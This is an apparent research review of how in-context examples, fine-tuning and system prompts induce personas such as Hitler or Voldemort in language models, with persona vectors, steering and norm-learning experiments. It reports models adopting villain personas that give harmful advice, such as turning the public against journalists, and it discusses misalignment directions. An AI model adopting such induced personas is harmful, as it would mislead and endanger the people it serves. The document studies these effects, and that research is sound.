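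A simpler explanation for the identity answers is that the model may rely more on examples whose layout matches the current question, which an attention head could do by matching the markers. This could be enough to answer "What year were you born?", because the question is so close to the facts in the prompt. Opinion questions are a better test of whether the markers control a whole persona, since no fact in the prompt answers them.

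Fine-tuning produced a similar division. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler that had markers, along with ordinary material, until it answered as Hitler to 60% of identity questions with the same markers. Adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt lowered this rate to 0% when those answers had the markers and raised it to 72% when they didn't. They conclude that the model keeps separate probabilities for the two formats. If the probabilities were fully separate, however, the unmarked answers would have left the rate at 60%. The rise could be chance if each percentage is based on 100 answers, as in the main experiment.

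In another experiment, the cue was a year instead of the markers. In the *Terminator* films, the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. In the 1984 setting, about 30% of Llama's answers were evil after 32 examples. GPT-4.1 reached 44% after a single example and later levelled off at 70% to 79%, although it had resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama. In the 1995 setting, both models gave evil answers between about 2% and 8% of the time. One example is very little evidence, so the year probably triggered something GPT-4.1 already associated with the films.

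### Facts that produced no persona

Three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues used up to 90 examples, about fifteen times as many as Llama needed to reach the halfway point with Hitler. All three sets come from the earlier fine-tuning research, and at least one can change a model's persona through training, since a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names takes on the character of someone living in the 1800s. The bird names therefore suggest a kind of speaker, but including them in a prompt did not make the models adopt that persona.

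Berczi and colleagues infer that the prompt has to point to a coherent character who appears widely in the training data. In Bayesian terms, examples can only shift weight to a concept the model already has. The model has such a concept of Hitler, because many documents present his biography, way of speaking and opinions together, but not of a person who happens to mention certain cities or dishes. The failures also limit Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which predicts a crossover for any persona if the examples have some effect and the prompt is long enough. The formula could fit these cases only if the prior were extremely low or the examples carried almost no evidence.

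However, the failed sets also differ from the Hitler facts in how directly they concern the speaker. An answer to "Where were you born?" is direct evidence about the responder's identity, while the name of a bird or a dish is mostly evidence about birds or food. The models may have failed to change because the examples hardly concerned the speaker, not because the models lacked a suitable character.

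Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide a better comparison because all of their examples are first-person biographical facts. They used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona and prompt length, they collected 25 answers to identity questions and 25 to open questions, and had a judge score the open answers from 0 to 100 for how in-character they were.

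| Number of facts | Answers that match the persona's identity | In-character score on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

Identity adoption reached 80% to 100% for more famous figures but stayed at 0% for more obscure ones, a difference hidden by the averages. This supports the claim that the character must be well known, without the complication of examples about birds or food. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a model can't name someone it has never read about. It could still pick up an obscure person's outlook, so a fairer test would compare the in-character scores of famous and obscure personas.

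Models can probably infer some norms from characters who aren't famous. In the questionnaires, models learned to answer as a narcissist and as a moral nihilist, which are types of people rather than named individuals. A blunt assistant would be a familiar type too. But if examples can only select a standard of conduct that the model has already learned, then norm inference is more like task recognition than task learning, and it would be hard to use a prompt to teach a model conduct that no familiar character shows.

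### Recognising the exercise

In the comments on the February post, a reader described trying to replicate the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. With 15 facts in the prompt, Llama did not always speak as Hitler. In one answer about gender roles, it wrote that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of somebody. In another, it wrote that "the individual in question" probably held traditional views. The reader concluded that the model was probably following an implied instruction or role-playing, and doubted that it had selected a persona.

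The reader had put all the questions and answers into one user message. Text there is weaker evidence about the assistant than the assistant's own turns, so a third-person answer is reasonable. Berczi and colleagues replied, without using this point to defend their result, that they had seen the same behaviour. They said that models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, then try to infer which one. In their words, "ICL persona induction is largely role-play", where ICL is in-context learning. In their early findings, some answers showed awareness of imitating someone, in the first or third person, and others did not.

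They still consider the result relevant to the persona selection model, the view of Marks and colleagues that a language model learns many characters from its training text and that later training brings out and refines one of them as the Assistant. They think a model that knows it is acting has still selected a character and taken on that character's behaviour. They suggest that personas from prompts are usually performed, while fine-tuned personas are more often "realised", a term they take from the philosopher David Chalmers.

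Even with this concession, Llama still inferred an identity, since nobody told it whom the facts described and it had to work that out before it could play the part. But the concession undermines the further claim that the facts changed the standard of conduct the model takes to be its own. If the model concludes "the user wants Hitler", its opinions change because it is complying with a perceived request. Its task is then to answer every question as Hitler would. That task extends to questions unlike those in the prompt, just as a norm does, so we can no longer use the transfer test to tell whether the model inferred a task or a norm.

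It can help to ask the model to step out of any character and say who it is, as *Personascope* does. The model usually dropped personas that came from facts in the prompt, and Berczi and colleagues class these as surface role-play. This is some evidence that the model had kept its ordinary persona available, although a model could also drop a persona just because the user asked it to.

They also used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. They scored how deeply it adopted the identity and how harmful its answers became, both from 0 to 1, with 32 samples for each part of the main comparison.

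| How GPT-4.1 received the persona | Depth of adoption | Drift towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on marked facts, with the markers present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning on plain facts | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System message with only "You are Lord Voldemort" | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System message that also asks it to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

With the facts in its prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists, so a persona can change the name a model gives without changing its standards. With the full system message, it advised turning the public against the journalists. The last two rows also show that an instruction to stay in character leads the model to express far more of the villain's values than the name does, as one would expect if the model was performing on request.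 Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed in response to the facts and mostly kept its assistant persona even with the full system message.

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to look for signs of role-play inside the model. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers tested false claims that each historical figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether, and false claims on similar subjects that the figure would have rejected. With 32 facts in the prompt, Llama's probe scores fell for both groups. They fell less for the claims the figure believed, but did not move towards the scores of true statements. Most of the difference between the groups also appeared when the facts came from other people's lives (0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right person), although in Qwen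 3 8B only the right person's facts produced it.

These results suggest that Llama can speak as Darwin while representing Darwin's errors as false, which it would have to do if it were knowingly playing a role. They don't rule out norm inference, because a model's behavior can change without a change in what it represents as true. The probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning is less clear than Berczi and colleagues' reply suggests. After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers in each figure's voice, it defended the figure's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time when challenged. Llama fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned defended 56% of the false claims in a separate test. Training alone does not seem to make a model believe what it says in character, though these training answers named the figure openly,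 unlike the Hitler facts.

It is harder to tell whether Llama was role-playing than whether GPT-4.1 was, because Llama's opinions changed a lot without any explicit request. A test could keep the Hitler facts as the assistant's own earlier answers, but have the user explain that they were part of a quiz that is now over and then ask for sincere advice about a quarrel with a friend. If the model was only role-playing, it should go back to answering as it usually does.

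## Demonstrated traits and demonstrated tasks inside the model

When a prompt contains a handful of antonym pairs, a few attention heads output a function vector, which later layers use to produce the right answer. When a prompt contains three blunt answers about cooking, the same heads might also produce something that makes the model answer a question about Lisbon bluntly. Traits might instead depend on a different mechanism, in which case the research on antonyms would reveal little about conduct.

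### How a persona vector is made

Research on traits has its own counterpart to the function vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, follow the same recipe, which for bluntness would run as follows:

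1. Write five pairs of system messages. One message in each pair tells the model to be blunt, and the other tells it to be courteous.
2. Ask the same 20 questions under every message, which gives 100 replies of each kind.
3. Have another language model score the replies for bluntness and coherence, and discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended manner.
4. Average the activations in one layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies, separately for each kind.
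5. Subtract the courteous average from the blunt one.

If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, the persona vector is v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻. The subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of reply have in common, such as their language and subject, but not other features that accompany the trait. Blunt replies tend to be short, so a vector for bluntness would partly be a vector for short replies.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Lu and colleagues later applied the method to a list of 240 traits.

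In this recipe the trait comes from an instruction, such as a system message telling the model to be blunt, so the vector marks blunt text whether the model is obeying, acting a part or following a standard it has inferred. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) needed vectors from unfinished versions of OLMo 3 7B, which had not yet learned to follow system messages. They therefore described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and let the model continue a story about what Alex would do. The resulting vectors also steered the finished chat model, so a direction found in text about Alex changed how the assistant itself answered. This means that a persona vector represents a trait without specifying whose trait it is.

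### Persona vectors and function vectors compared

| | Function vector | Persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the average | Outputs of a few attention heads, over prompts with worked examples | All activations in one layer, over replies with and without the trait, then subtracted |
| Basis for selection | Heads that help to restore the right answer when the examples are shuffled | Replies that a judge model rates as showing or lacking the trait |
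| Where researchers read it | The last token of the prompt, before the answer | Every token of the reply |
| What it should change | Which answer goes with a given input | The manner or values of replies to any question |
| Causal test it has passed | Adding it makes the model do the task without examples | Adding it strengthens the trait on new questions, and subtracting it weakens the trait |

The most important difference between function vectors and persona vectors here is where researchers read them. A function vector exists before the model has written any of its answer, so its information must come from the prompt. A persona vector comes from activations recorded while the model is writing in character, which reflect both the words it has just written and whatever led it to write them. Function vectors are therefore closer to what a model takes from examples, and persona vectors are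 closer to how it expresses a trait.

Causal tests of tasks also have clearer outcomes than causal tests of traits, because an antonym is right or wrong, while a judge has to rate malice or humour. Strong steering can make the text incoherent, so a higher trait score is convincing only if the replies still make sense. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, coherence collapsed at steering strengths that, for all but one trait, changed scores on a standard knowledge test by at most half a point.

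Both kinds of vector work when added to the activations, work best in the middle layers, and lose their effect in late ones. We would expect this of any information that later layers use, so these similarities don't show that one mechanism produces both kinds.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* shows how separate two linear representations can be in one small network. The researchers trained transformers to predict the rolls of loaded dice, with three common dice and many rare ones. With enough variety in training, a network could predict both the common dice and dice absent from its training, using two sets of directions at nearly right angles. Removing the directions for the common dice raised the error on those dice by 211% of the amount by which context had reduced it, so the network did worse than with no context. For new dice, the figure was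 12%. Removing the other set of directions raised the error by 4% of that reduction for common dice and 96% for new ones. Nobody has published this kind of double test for a trait and a task in a large model.

The timing of the two mechanisms in training doesn't separate them either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of OLMo 3's training, whereas function-vector heads appeared about 11% of the way through Pythia's. But OLMo 3 trained on far more text. Its vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, and Pythia's function-vector heads appeared after roughly 34 billion. That gap is small given how much the models and methods differ.

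### Whether examples move a model towards a persona

Persona vectors can also be used to measure traits. Chen and colleagues put varying numbers of examples of a trait in the prompt, then compared the model's position along the persona vector just before it replied with how strongly the reply showed the trait. The two were correlated across all prompts, but more weakly among prompts of the same type.

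That limits what the correlation can show. Suppose replies score about 5 for bluntness after courteous examples and about 80 after blunt ones, and the position along the vector also differs between the two groups. The overall correlation will then be high, even if the vector can't predict which replies in the blunt group will be bluntest. The vector would indicate that the prompt contains blunt examples, but it might not determine how blunt the answer is.

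*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* applies one method to both tasks and personas, which allows a more direct comparison. In the persona experiment, each prompt for Llama 3.1 8B listed first-person statements by one persona (a psychopath, someone interested in science or an agreeable person) and ended with "Another statement about myself:". For each persona, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of that line, after 128 statements, to get one vector. They then described the activations after shorter lists as a weighted mixture of the three vectors, with weights summing to 1. The table gives the results for lists of a psychopath's statements.

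| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the psychopath's vector | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of variation that the mixture explains | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

In a question-and-answer version, the weights correlated at 0.92 with the model's yes-or-no answers, the measure that Bigelow and colleagues used. Word tasks such as antonyms and translation showed the same pattern after fewer examples. In 12 models, the largest weight corresponded to the correct task out of five 18% to 32% of the time after one example, about as often as guessing would, and at least 97% of the time after four.

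Activations move towards a persona's vector as examples accumulate, much as they move towards a task's. But part of this pattern comes from the method. The weights have to start at one third because the three prompts are identical before any statements. The vectors themselves come from lists of 128 statements, so activations from the longest lists were always likely to resemble them. The weight can also be misleading on its own. In the second row of the table, it is already 0.60 after 16 statements, but the mixture accounts for only 16% of the variation in the activations.

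Continuing a list of statements is itself a task, and a model can do it well without adopting the speaker's values. These vectors also differ from Chen and colleagues' persona vectors because they come from examples at a single position, not from contrasting replies. It is unknown whether the two kinds point in similar directions. The researchers have not yet tested whether steering along their vectors changes a large model's behavior.

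### Steering directions computed with examples in the prompt

The steering directions of Bigelow and colleagues are differences between two averages, like persona vectors, and come from a single position, like function vectors. That position is the end of a text containing a question and either the persona's answer or the opposite answer.

Bigelow and colleagues found that such directions steer less effectively when computed with examples in the prompt than when computed from a single question, once all are scaled to the same length. This is evidence against treating such a direction as a persona's equivalent of a function vector. Function vectors come from prompts full of examples, so examples should make an equivalent direction clearer. The direction also became much longer after the first example, and further examples strengthened its scaled effect only slightly.

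One possible reason is that the final answer in a series also fits the earlier answers or breaks with them. If the same examples preceded both contrasted answers, the difference would partly represent consistency with the prompt, and adding it to a new prompt would not necessarily bring out the persona. Another possibility is that a single answer changes little once many examples have established who is speaking, so the difference contains less information about the persona and more about the words "Yes" and "No". Computing directions from prompts with mixed or irrelevant examples would help decide between these explanations.

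Adding an average of complete activations also transfers tasks poorly, at least to prompts without examples, so the result does not show that traits and tasks use different mechanisms. In Todd and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, a vector built from selected attention heads worked far better on such prompts. A fair comparison would therefore build the trait vector from selected heads too. To select them, an experimenter would copy each head's output from a prompt with blunt examples into one with a random mixture of blunt and courteous examples, and keep the heads that make the reply blunter.

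### A direction that tracked misalignment without controlling it

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* shows why a direction that varies with conduct may still not produce it. Its behavioural experiments used Gemini, whose activations are not public, so the researchers turned to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. They used four kinds of prompt, with harmful or safe advice and with or without a request to continue in the same manner. From these they computed the direction

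d = (harmful, request − harmful, no request) − (safe, request − safe, no request),

where each term is an average activation in layer 12 of 24. This is the same difference of differences as in the behavioural experiment, with activations in place of misalignment rates. It should isolate what is specific to harmful advice presented as behaviour to continue.

The direction generalized well. The researchers fitted it to half of the questions with financial advice, then measured the same difference of differences along it on the other half, using new prompt templates. The result was 24.7 in the model's internal units, both for these questions and for sports advice, which was not used in the fitting. None of 100 random directions gave as large an effect. The direction was also nearly at right angles to one that separated harmful from safe content, so it was not simply a detector of harmful text.

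Steering along this direction, however, did not control the model's behaviour. Without steering, 20.3% of the model's answers were misaligned when it was given harmful financial advice and a request to continue. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths lowered the rate to 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, so the strongest subtraction had the smallest effect. Random directions gave rates of 6% to 22%, and subtracting the direction for harmful content gave 6.2%. Adding the direction should have raised the rate but lowered it to 9.4%. Without the request to continue, the rate stayed at zero. The researchers therefore make no causal claim about the direction.

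The failure has several possible explanations. The model may represent this kind of prompt in a form that later layers don't use when choosing an answer. A difference between differences may also mix several signals that the model uses separately. Or layer 12 may be the wrong place to intervene, since steering often works in only a few layers. The rates are also consistent with samples of 64 answers. If the samples were that small, the fall from 20.3% to 12.5% is a difference of five answers, and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

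Even a successful test would have been only indirect evidence about demonstrations. The direction represents a response to an explicit request, and a model that was only following instructions could have such a direction too. The transfer from finance to sports doesn't rule this out, because the request was present in both.

### Attention heads that carry style

Izawa and colleagues come closest to identifying the attention heads responsible for a trait. For each of six traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless), they split the persona vector into the contributions of individual heads. They then scored each head by how closely the direction of its contribution matched that of the combined output of its layer's heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same three heads in layer 20 stood out for every trait. Llama 3.1 8B also had three such heads, all in layer 14. They call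 these style modulation heads.

Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen system messages that asked for a trait and zeroed the high-scoring heads in three of its layers, one after another. Trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. The replies stayed coherent, and the model kept its general knowledge. Removing only the high-scoring heads in layer 20 did not change its score on an instruction-following test. So although the traits came from an instruction, the model probably does not need these heads to follow instructions in general.

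Style modulation heads resemble function-vector heads in that a small set of them carries many traits, just as a small set of function-vector heads carries many tasks. The two kinds of heads may also be in similar layers. In the base versions of these two models, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* found that word tasks were most distinct at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, almost exactly where Izawa and colleagues found the style heads.

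This could easily be a coincidence, because both methods tend to pick out middle layers and a layer in these models has about thirty heads. Style heads may also be less concentrated in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found them spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They did not report whether style heads overlap with function-vector or induction heads, or use examples to bring out the traits.

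### The missing experiment

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have disabled induction or function-vector heads and measured the effect on a trait that a model picked up from examples. The experiment would be feasible with existing methods, and could use a chat model such as Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of prompt: antonym pairs, blunt answers about cooking, an instruction to be blunt, and courteous answers about cooking as a baseline. All but the antonym prompts would end with a question from the user, about eggs in some runs and about Lisbon in others.

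The experimenter would then disable function-vector heads, induction heads or style modulation heads in separate runs, excluding any head that belongs to more than one group, as Yin and Steinhardt do for the first two groups. If removing the function-vector heads stops the model from producing correct antonyms and also removes the bluntness that came from examples, but not the bluntness that came from the instruction, traits and tasks would share a mechanism for processing examples. If removing the style heads weakens both kinds of bluntness and leaves the antonyms intact, traits would also have their own mechanism for expression, which is compatible with the first result.

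The question about Lisbon is needed because "blunt about cooking" is also a task. If disabling the function-vector heads makes the answer about eggs courteous but leaves the answer about Lisbon blunt, the model must carry the general trait through some other mechanism. If both answers become courteous, the same heads carry the narrow task and the general norm, so we can't tell from which heads are active whether the model has inferred the task or the norm.

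Such an experiment would need careful controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined this kind of test in GPT-2 small and found five heads whose removal had a larger effect than removing random heads or other heads from the same layer. But the evidence that these heads mattered only for the task being tested was not robust. It recommends a continuous measure that isn't already near its maximum or minimum, matched control heads, and data not used to choose the heads. For bluntness, this means using few enough examples that the model is only moderately blunt before any heads are removed. Wang also found that some heads oppose the demonstrated answer, and removing them together with heads that support it can hide the effect of both.

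Long replies pose another difficulty, which the antonym task avoids. Once a model has written a blunt first sentence, it may stay blunt by continuing its own text, even if the heads that read the examples are disabled. Izawa and colleagues disabled the heads they studied throughout the prompt and the reply, which limits this problem. The experimenter could also score the first sentence separately.

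The reverse test, which copies heads' outputs from a prompt with blunt examples into a courteous conversation, could use a method from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). That study inserts the outputs of single heads from a misaligned fine-tuned model into the original model and measures how much each contributes to a direction associated with misalignment. The method works for traits that only show over a whole reply, because it doesn't need a correct next word. The failed steering test in gpt-oss-20B is a reason to check first that the chosen direction makes replies blunter. Otherwise, the experiment could identify heads that contribute to a direction that doesn't affect what the model writes.

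## Learning a community's hidden rules from behaviour and sanctions

In most of the prompts discussed so far, the examples were the assistant's own earlier answers. For a model that joins a group, the evidence is instead what the members do and how they react when someone does otherwise. The reactions matter because members can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose everyone on a cooking forum writes curt answers. This may be just a shared habit among busy people who would welcome a courteous newcomer. But if they ignore anyone who opens with a pleasantry, curtness is an enforced norm, a rule that a group upholds by sanctioning those who break it.

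In this section, a norm is a rule that a community enforces, whereas "norm inference" covers any standard of conduct for the responder, enforced or not. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out from interaction alone which rules a community enforces. A newcomer needs to distinguish those rules from habits and also conclude that they apply to newcomers. For example, a model could detect that everyone else is curt without inferring that it should be curt too.

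### Why researchers use arbitrary rules

If a model thanks people in a polite group, it may have learned this from the group or from its training. Researchers can largely avoid this ambiguity by choosing rules that nobody would guess. *Silly Rules*, by Hadfield and co-authors, defines "silly rules" as those with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and argues that they make a system of norms more robust and adaptable. Real communities have many such rules, including dress codes and greeting rituals, so an experiment with silly rules is less artificial than it sounds.

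Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 such rules. Thirty-eight come from a test of instruction following, such as including a dagger symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with "(end)". The other ten involve invented words, for example opening with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal".

Chat models follow some of these rules anyway. Newcomers most often followed the rule to write at least three paragraphs (66% of the time), but many answers would meet it by default, so the invented words are better evidence of learning.

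### A debate with a hidden rule

In the experiment, two established members and a newcomer discuss difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds. The members run on GPT-5 nano and the newcomer on Gemma 3 4B, both small models. The members know the rule and always follow it. If the newcomer's last message followed it too, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more across 50 questions.

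Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, and it rarely followed the rule. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed in this condition. The instructions may have contributed, because they don't mention a rule. They tell the newcomer to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if others won't engage, and a model could take that as advice to argue better or be friendlier.

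The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar et al., 2024) had proposed this kind of component to help AI agents cooperate. Wynn and colleagues compared four designs.

| Module | How it rewrites the draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the draft consistent with the patterns in the members' transcripts |
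| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in one or two sentences, then edits the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, then states the rule and edits |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule to be and how strongly it enforces it, then states the rule and edits |

The modules helped considerably. Direct Edit, which never states a rule, did best, following the rule about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B as the model inside the module to 63% with Gemma 4 31B. Averaged over the modules, Gemma 4 31B reached 69%, compared with about 35% for both Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano.

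Some failures were probably errors of execution. Newcomers followed rules about exact word counts only 17% of the time, and a model can infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. But execution errors can't explain why Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit followed a rule to open with "gramblix" 62% of the time and a rule to open with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The two rules differ only in the invented word, so a model that could infer a required opening should do about equally well on both.

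### Copying habits along with the rule

A newcomer could follow a rule by copying everything the members do. To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members irrelevant habits, drawn from the same list as the rules but never enforced. In one community, the rule was to include a lightning symbol, and the habits were a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning symbol but described the rule as requiring all four features.

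Wynn and colleagues plot the copying rates without giving exact numbers, but they report that the better a model followed the rule, the more often it also copied habits, and that many models copied habits more often than they followed the rule. The modules that use information about sanctions copied somewhat less. The researchers call this behaviour over-imitation, a term from research on children, and conclude that current models are good at mimicry but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces.

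The two rates are not directly comparable, because copying any one of the three habits counts as over-imitation. A newcomer that included each of the four features half the time, independently, would follow the rule 50% of the time but copy at least one habit 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, even though it treated all four alike. "Side" is also an ordinary English word that can appear by accident.

Direct Edit's prompt instructs the model to make the draft consistent with the members' communication patterns, which include their habits, so copying a habit also follows the instructions. The prompts for the other three modules request a rule, so copying there is better evidence of a failure to separate rules from habits.

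Each habit belonged to an individual member, so the transcripts contained messages without "velmish" that still received proper replies. These could have shown the newcomer that the word wasn't required. The newcomer could also have run its own test. If it always includes both the lightning symbol and "velmish", getting an answer doesn't change the odds, because an answer is equally probable whether the rule requires one or both. If it leaves out "velmish" and still gets an answer, "velmish" can't be required.

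But copying everything is also sensible when it has no downside and breaking the rule means being ignored. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit. A selective learner should drop the sonnet and keep the symbol. Instead, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half.

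Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept copying the habits even when doing so left fewer words for the rest of the answer. This is likely, since a sonnet would use up much of the 200 words. However, the drop is only indirect evidence of copying, and the new habits differed in kind as well as length. A symbol may simply be harder to spot among sonnets and timelines. An experiment could isolate the effect of the word limit by giving members the long-winded habits both with and without it and counting how often the newcomer copies them.

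### Over-imitation in children and adults

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes the original finding, in which three- and four-year-olds watched someone extract a reward from a transparent puzzle box and copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that many later studies found children copying visibly ineffective steps from around 14 months of age.

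According to Wynn and colleagues, children copy pointless actions because they infer that the actions are norms, and they copy less when another explanation is available or when copying has a downside. The models in the study, by contrast, copy regardless of these cues.

Other research makes the contrast less sharp. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found that children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied at high rates, which it describes as consistent with indiscriminate copying. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

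The tasks also differ. A child at a transparent box can see which steps are useless. In the debate, the enforced rule is as useless for answering the question as the habits are, so judging usefulness doesn't help identify the rule. A fairer comparison would put people in the same debate, with the same silent refusals and 200-word limit.

### Fifty rules in a grid world

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested stronger models in a setting where sanctions are much easier to interpret. A newcomer moves around a simple map of a place such as a café, one square at a time, among at least five other agents. It has two goals, for instance to reach a seat and then leave. A hidden rule restricts how everyone may go about this. There are 50 rules in four families:

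- access, such as a ban on leaving by the bottom door
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination, meaning the shape of the queue at a counter
- allocation, such as seating people by the colour of their shirts

An agent that breaks the rule displays a red X for one turn. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, as many as it earns for both goals together.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and states its current belief about the rule at every step. Its final belief is then fixed and included in the prompt as it faces new situations in the café and in an unfamiliar layout. Li and colleagues arranged these situations so that the shortest route always breaks the rule. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the rule.

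| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempts | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The four smaller open models reached at most 3.3% in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 91% of the time when it knew the rule, so most of its failures must come from not having learned the rule. The small drop in new layouts is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because a model that has written down "never use the bottom door" only needs to follow its own note.

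The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it is the best of about four attempts at each rule, while the models' scores are averages. Fifty participants each tried two rules from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each rule.

The models also have different strengths. On queueing rules, Opus 5 succeeded in 32 of 48 café episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 10. On allocation rules, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16 of 33 episodes and Opus 5 in 10, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

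### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs became more accurate after they were sanctioned, improved less after someone else was sanctioned, and hardly improved after they saw others comply. Most human participants reported that they had relied on watching others, or had relied equally on watching others and on their own violations.

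In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must stay a certain distance from anyone in another group. It maintained this inference from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that would have broken such a rule. It revised the inference only when it received a sanction itself.

A good learner would also change its beliefs more after its own violations, up to a point. The newcomer acts on its belief, so a sanction usually shows that the belief is wrong, whereas a single lawful move by someone else fits many possible rules. This doesn't account for the 173 moves, because even one unpunished breach should have cast serious doubt on the supposed rule. The presentation may have contributed, since the prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words and its record of recent steps noted them, while violations by others appeared as marks in the image.

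Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its rate of success at both tasks on new rules from the same families rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

### Why the two habit tests disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits mislead a model. They took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents a habit. These agents all left by the same door in the tests of procedure rules, and paused after each step in the tests of access and allocation rules. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules and never named the habit as the rule. Its performance fell on the other two, which forbid a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and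 right of way.

This does not necessarily contradict Wynn and colleagues' result, because they count copied habits, while Li and colleagues count successful episodes. A newcomer that copied the habit of pausing after every step could still reach both goals in time without breaking any rule, and so get a perfect score. With the procedure rules, the task already told the newcomer which door to use, so it had an explicit reason not to copy the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are therefore weaker evidence than the fact that it never named the habit as the rule.

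Model strength may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in most of the debate experiments. But within those experiments, the models that followed rules better also copied more. Strong models in NormGym also inferred rules that didn't exist. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the true rule or the instructions. In one case, it described the required queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. These additions resemble the Theory of Mind module's requirement for "velmish".

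The setting probably matters at least as much, because a red X marks one agent's move at one moment, while "No response." follows an entire message, any feature of which could be the problem. Li and colleagues also used only rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, which left less room for confusion than Wynn and colleagues' wider range of rules.

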